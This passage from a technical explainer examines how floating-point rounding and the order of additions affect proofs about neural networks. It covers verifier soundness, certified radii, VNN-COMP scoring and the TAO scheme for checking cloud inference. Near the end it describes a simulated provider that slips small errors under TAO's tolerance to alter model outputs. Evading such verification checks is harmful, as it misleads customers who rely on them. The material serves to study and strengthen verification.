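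Size is the larger obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42% of the tasks about single layers, which have at most ten inputs, but less than 10% of the tasks in each category of complete networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 tasks about controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and the other tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 tasks about networks that estimate probability densities. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 tasks about networks with a known Lipschitz constant, and ten of those 16 involved networks with four neurons per layer.

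Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 tasks and gave ten wrong answers, while its 2026 version solved 114 and gave none. An earlier edition of the benchmark did help to remove errors, as ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 to zero after its developers saw the results.

A proof about C code also depends on the compiler. Yang and colleagues mention CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning, including its floating-point arithmetic. With CompCert, a proof about the source code would carry over to the machine code, but CompCert doesn't produce code for GPUs.

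### Choosing between the options

| Option | Orders covered | What must hold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-order bound | All | Known format; ordinary rounded additions | Fewer proofs, especially with few digits |
| Interval along the known tree | One | Same library, driver, hardware and batch shape | Slower execution; finding out the order |
| Exact summation | All | A single rounding for each dot product | Several times the work |
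| Integer network | All | No saturation and no rounding of partial sums | Converting the network and checking it again |
| Verification of the code | One | A compiler that preserves the arithmetic | Works only for very small networks |

For an ordinary float32 network, fixing the order often gains little. Murray's certifier lost very few MNIST certificates when it allowed for rounding, and a proof that covers every order remains valid after a driver update that changes only the order. The case for a fixed order is stronger for CIFAR-10, where the certifier lost more than half of its certificates, or more than a quarter with extra measurements. Even a library that only guaranteed to add in pairs would provide part of the gain.

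In principle, networks with 16-bit numbers have the most to gain from fixing the order, because Murray's certifier proved nothing in float16. But these networks often run on matrix units that cut off digits, where following the additions step by step isn't enough. These units usually keep their totals to at least 24 binary digits, so a bound on the digits they cut off could be reasonably tight without a fixed order.

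## Which verification claims fail, and which survive?

Reordering additions changes the outputs a machine computes but not the mathematical function the network defines. A claim about the function therefore still holds when the order changes, but a claim about the machine's outputs may fail. It is often unclear which kind of claim a publication is making.

| Claim | What a change of order does to it | Premise that repairs or extends it |
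|---|---|---|
| "The real-valued network is robust" | Nothing | None needed |
| "The verifier is sound under floating point", meaning its own arithmetic | Nothing | To cover the deployed network: a bound on that network's rounding |
| "A checker confirmed the proof in exact arithmetic" | Nothing | To cover the deployed network: the same bound |
| "The deployed network is robust", inferred from a proof about the real-valued one | Can make it false | A verified margin larger than the any-order error |
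| "The verifier is complete" | Nothing for the real-valued network; in deployment, close cases can go either way | One fully specified execution, or "unknown" as a permitted answer |
| "This input is a counterexample" | Can make it false | A violation larger than the rounding errors of both executions |
| "The certified radius is r", where a program rounded r | Nothing, but r may already be too large | Rounding r down |
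| "This model produced this output" | An honest rerun can return different bits | A tolerance that covers every order |

### Proofs about the mathematical function

A float32 weight is an exact number, so a trained network defines one exact function, whatever library or hardware runs it. A proof about that function does not automatically apply to a network with different weights, such as one where a compiler has folded batch normalisation into a layer.

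Verifiers usually read an exported ONNX file rather than the program that will run. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between the two the "implementation gap". They write that most verification publications implicitly assume that a guarantee about the exported network extends to the original implementation. The export is largely manual and unverified. The format also leaves much unspecified. For example, its documentation defines convolution in one sentence, which amounts to saying that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output.

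To bound a floating-point sum for every order of additions, we need only the number of terms, their sizes and the number format. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that we can verify a floating-point network only if we know the order of all its operations. That holds for a proof that follows one execution step by step, but it is too strong as a general claim.

Tobler and colleagues (2025) calculate their certificates exactly, using fractions, but the certificates apply only to the real-valued network. Murray points out that Tobler and colleagues state this condition themselves. The float32 counterexamples therefore don't contradict their theorem, but they do show that the certificates don't necessarily hold for the float32 network.

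Even the real-valued claim needs care in Murray's search among stored images, because the certifier received the margin that the float32 network computed. The exact margin can be smaller by the rounding error at that image, so a certificate that passes by less than this error proves nothing about either the real-valued or the float32 network. Running the network once with fractions would fix this.

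Some verifiers, such as Marabou, produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating point, while a later checker in the language Imandra uses exact arithmetic and runs more slowly. The exact checker gives better grounds for believing the proof, but the proof is still about the real-valued network.

A certifier can also be sound without being exact. Tobler and colleagues' method needs tens of hours to bound how much the first layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier can stretch a vector. Murray does the calculation in float64, tracks the rounding error and adds it to the result. This takes 19.5 seconds for all layers and agrees with the exact method to about ten digits.

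### Two meanings of "sound under floating point"

Floating-point soundness can refer to the verifier's own arithmetic or to the network's. Most verifiers claim neither. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduce developers' descriptions of 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and only PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness there. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

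PyRAT, a verifier from the French institute CEA-List, bounds neurons with zonotopes and rounds outward. Murray treats outward rounding as a remedy for rounding error in the verifier's own calculation, so it supports theoretical soundness. It does not by itself give practical soundness, because the earlier induction proof doesn't cover zonotopes.

PyRAT's developers have also narrowed their claim. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), they claimed floating-point soundness without qualification, but their 2026 entry adds "on CPU". The reason, according to Tsao and Talbot in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), is that PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over the direction of rounding. PyRAT competed on a machine without a GPU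 in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so in 2026 the guarantee covers only the results it computed on the CPU.

Tsao and Talbot's verifier, JET, does round outward on a GPU. It treats the network, the input region and the negation of the desired property as a set of equations and inequalities. It encloses the possible solutions in boxes, discards every box that cannot contain a solution, and splits the others. If no box is left, no input violates the property. Tsao and Talbot call a method sound if it never loses a solution in the real numbers, which is theoretical soundness. They cite Szász and colleagues as a motivation, but JET does not address the order of additions in the deployed network.

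JET was compared with four other verifiers on nine networks from the SAT ReLU benchmark. Each network encodes a logical formula, so the right answer is known in advance. With five minutes per network and all attack programs switched off, JET found counterexamples for two networks and ran out of time on the other seven. The GPU version of PyRAT reported false proofs for those two networks. α,β-CROWN also reported false proofs for both networks on a CPU and for one of them on a GPU.

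Tsao and Talbot attribute these errors to rounding. That is plausible, because a counterexample in this benchmark has to bring an otherwise positive output down to zero, and a lower bound that is even slightly too high rules it out. But the CPU version of PyRAT ran out of time on both networks, so the test did not compare the same program with and without outward rounding. Nine networks are also too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

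### Certified radii that are too large

Some certifiers report a radius around an input within which they guarantee that the label won't change. If the program rounds this radius up, the guarantee is false even for the real-valued network, regardless of the order of additions.

A margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 3 give a true radius of 2/3. In three-digit decimals, rounding to nearest gives 0.667, which is too large. At a distance of 0.6668, the margin may have fallen to 2 − 3 × 0.6668 = −0.0004, and the label may have changed. Rounding down gives 0.666, which is safe.

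Murray reports that Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2024) that rounding inflates certified radii in this way, and that they found inputs with a different label in the gap between the true radius and the reported one. Outward rounding in the certifier is enough to fix this.

Randomised smoothing has a related problem. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and derives a certified radius from the share of copies assigned to each class. Its proof treats the noisy input as a real number, but Voráček and Hein (2023) pointed out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* that a computer rounds the sum of input and noise. The rounded digits can reveal the original input, and a classifier that depends on them can receive a false certificate. Rounding the radius down doesn't fix this, because the error is in the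 noise itself.

### When a proof carries over to the deployed network

Suppose a theoretically sound verifier has proved that, for every input in a region, the exact score of class c exceeds the exact score of class j by at least m. Let E_c and E_j be bounds on the rounding errors of the two scores that hold for every input in the region and every order of additions. The computed score of c is at most E_c too low, and that of j is at most E_j too high. The deployed network therefore always ranks c above j if

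m > E_c + E_j.

If this holds for every other class j, the deployed network assigns label c to every input in the region, whatever the order of additions. Comparing two floating-point numbers is exact, so choosing the largest score adds no rounding error.

If both scores come from neurons like the earlier one with 784 inputs, each float32 error is at most about 0.0018, so any verified margin above 0.0036 still holds in floating point. In float16, each error is at most 15, so the margin would have to exceed 30, although neither score can be larger than 39.2.

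In a deeper network, the bounds must include errors inherited from earlier layers. Adding E_c and E_j then somewhat overestimates the error in the margin, because both scores use the same computed outputs from the previous layer. If a hidden neuron has weight 1 in both scores, an error of 0.01 in its output shifts both scores equally and doesn't change the margin. Murray's certifier accounts for this by multiplying the inherited error by the difference between the two classes' weights. The new errors in the last layer don't cancel this way, because the machine adds up each score separately.

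Many verifiers report only whether the margin is positive. A user can calculate the error bounds first and then ask the verifier to prove that the margin exceeds E_c + E_j. The verifier can then safely make the simplifications described earlier (merging neurons, cancelling terms or replacing a stable ReLU with the identity), because its proof only has to hold for the real-valued network and the error bounds cover the rounding. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating properties, could not express linear arithmetic constraints like this one. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, was meant to remove that limit. A user can also express the constraint by adding a layer that computes the margin.

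The inequality also defines robustness for a network whose outputs vary, because it fixes class c in advance. The usual definition requires altered images to get the same label as the original. If the original's label depends on the order of additions, there is no single label to compare with.

### Completeness and counterexamples

A complete verifier decides every claim about the real-valued network, but claims about the deployed network remain undecided when the exact margin lies between −(E_c + E_j) and E_c + E_j. Deciding them would require the exact range of results over all possible orders of addition.

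Outward rounding limits completeness even for the real-valued network, because splitting the input region cannot make an interval narrower than the width that rounding alone creates. For the constants ω + 1 − ω, the interval stays [0, 2] however often the verifier splits the region, and a margin that depends on this sum may stay undecided until the verifier uses more digits. PyRAT's 2025 entry nonetheless describes the tool as both sound under floating point and certain to reach a verdict on any ReLU network, given enough time. JET allows for undecided cases by returning "unknown" if it has found no counterexample and still has undecided boxes narrower than a set limit, which was 10^-6 in the tests.

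Counterexamples can fail, just as proofs can. Cordeiro and colleagues mention that some counterexamples from real-valued verifiers do not work on a floating-point implementation of the same network. Reversing the margin condition shows which ones do work. Let E = E_c + E_j, and suppose class c is correct but one execution puts class j ahead by v. In exact arithmetic, j is then ahead by at least v − E, and in any other execution by at least v − 2E. The input is therefore a counterexample for the real-valued network if v > E, and for every order of additions if v > 2E.

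VNN-COMP has to deal with this when scoring tools, since they earn 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, and often nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Kaulen and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. The organisers then run the network on that input in ONNX Runtime and ignore the output that the tool reported. The organisers wrote to participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one type of hardware but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results for 2025, one with a small tolerance and one without, and only the fifth and sixth places differed between them.

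However, a tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose the property is that an output stays below 1, and the output's true maximum is 0.99995. A proof of this property is correct, but if the judges allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the input that produces 0.99995 also counts as a counterexample.

The 2026 rules avoid this. The input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property outright, the counterexample is correct and tools that claimed a proof can be penalised. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against any other tool's proof.

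Ladner and colleagues concede that the rules cannot provide "an implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases. The competition compares a claim about one execution with proofs that mostly concern the real-valued network. A correct proof about that network can therefore lose 150 points to a counterexample that exists only in ONNX Runtime. The false proofs for the Order 2 network of Szász and colleagues would pass unless ONNX Runtime added in an order that shifts the labels. The reference execution can also vary somewhat, because its CPU depends on the machine each team chose.

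### Claims that a model produced an output

A customer who pays a cloud provider to run a known model may want evidence that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one. Someone else can check by repeating the calculation, but requiring identical bits would wrongly flag honest providers whose hardware adds in a different order. Yao and colleagues designed TAO to accept any result within a tolerance.

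The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result, and anyone may rerun the model and challenge it. In a dispute, the two sides divide the network into parts and look for the first part whose outputs differ too much. They repeat this until they reach a single operation, such as one matrix product, whose inputs they agree on. TAO then checks that operation against one of two thresholds.

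The theoretical threshold comes from worst-case rounding analysis, much like the any-order bound. TAO applies it to one operation at a time, because a bound for an entire deep network would be too wide to be useful. Yao and colleagues give a deterministic form and a narrower, probabilistic form, which has a stated confidence of at least 99.93% and which they prefer in practice. Only the deterministic form can serve as a guarantee, because the probabilistic one assumes that rounding errors behave like random numbers.

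Even the deterministic form needs a correction. It limits the distance between a computed result and the exact one, but the check compares the provider's result with a reference that is also rounded, so two honest results can differ by up to twice the bound. For ω and six ones, the bound is about 6, but one order of addition returns ω and another returns ω + 8. If the reference uses the first order and the provider the second, the check rejects an honest result. Doubling the threshold would prevent this for sums. For operations with several steps, Yao and colleagues also keep only the leading error terms and ignore the rounding in the calculation of the bound itself.

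With these corrections, the guarantee would protect an honest provider from a false accusation, but it would not show that the provider computed an accepted result honestly. Yao and colleagues simulated a provider that changes the model's answer by adding small errors to its operations, each within the threshold. Under the deterministic threshold, the attack succeeded for up to 58.6% of targets in one group with the language model BERT-large and up to 12.6% with Qwen3-8B, but never with the image classifier ResNet-152. Under the probabilistic threshold, it succeeded only with Qwen3-8B, for at most 2.4% of targets.

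Yao and colleagues set the empirical threshold by running each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recording how far each operation's outputs differed between GPUs, and multiplying the largest differences by three. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. If a result passes the theoretical check, a committee can rerun the operation and vote on whether it also meets the empirical threshold. The vote works only if most members are honest.

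No simulated attack succeeded under the empirical threshold, and TAO raised no dispute in tests with 1,000 honest inputs. These results are good evidence that the threshold works on the GPUs and software that Yao and colleagues measured, but it is not a guarantee. Only the factor of three protects an honest provider who uses a fifth type of GPU or a new library that groups the additions differently.
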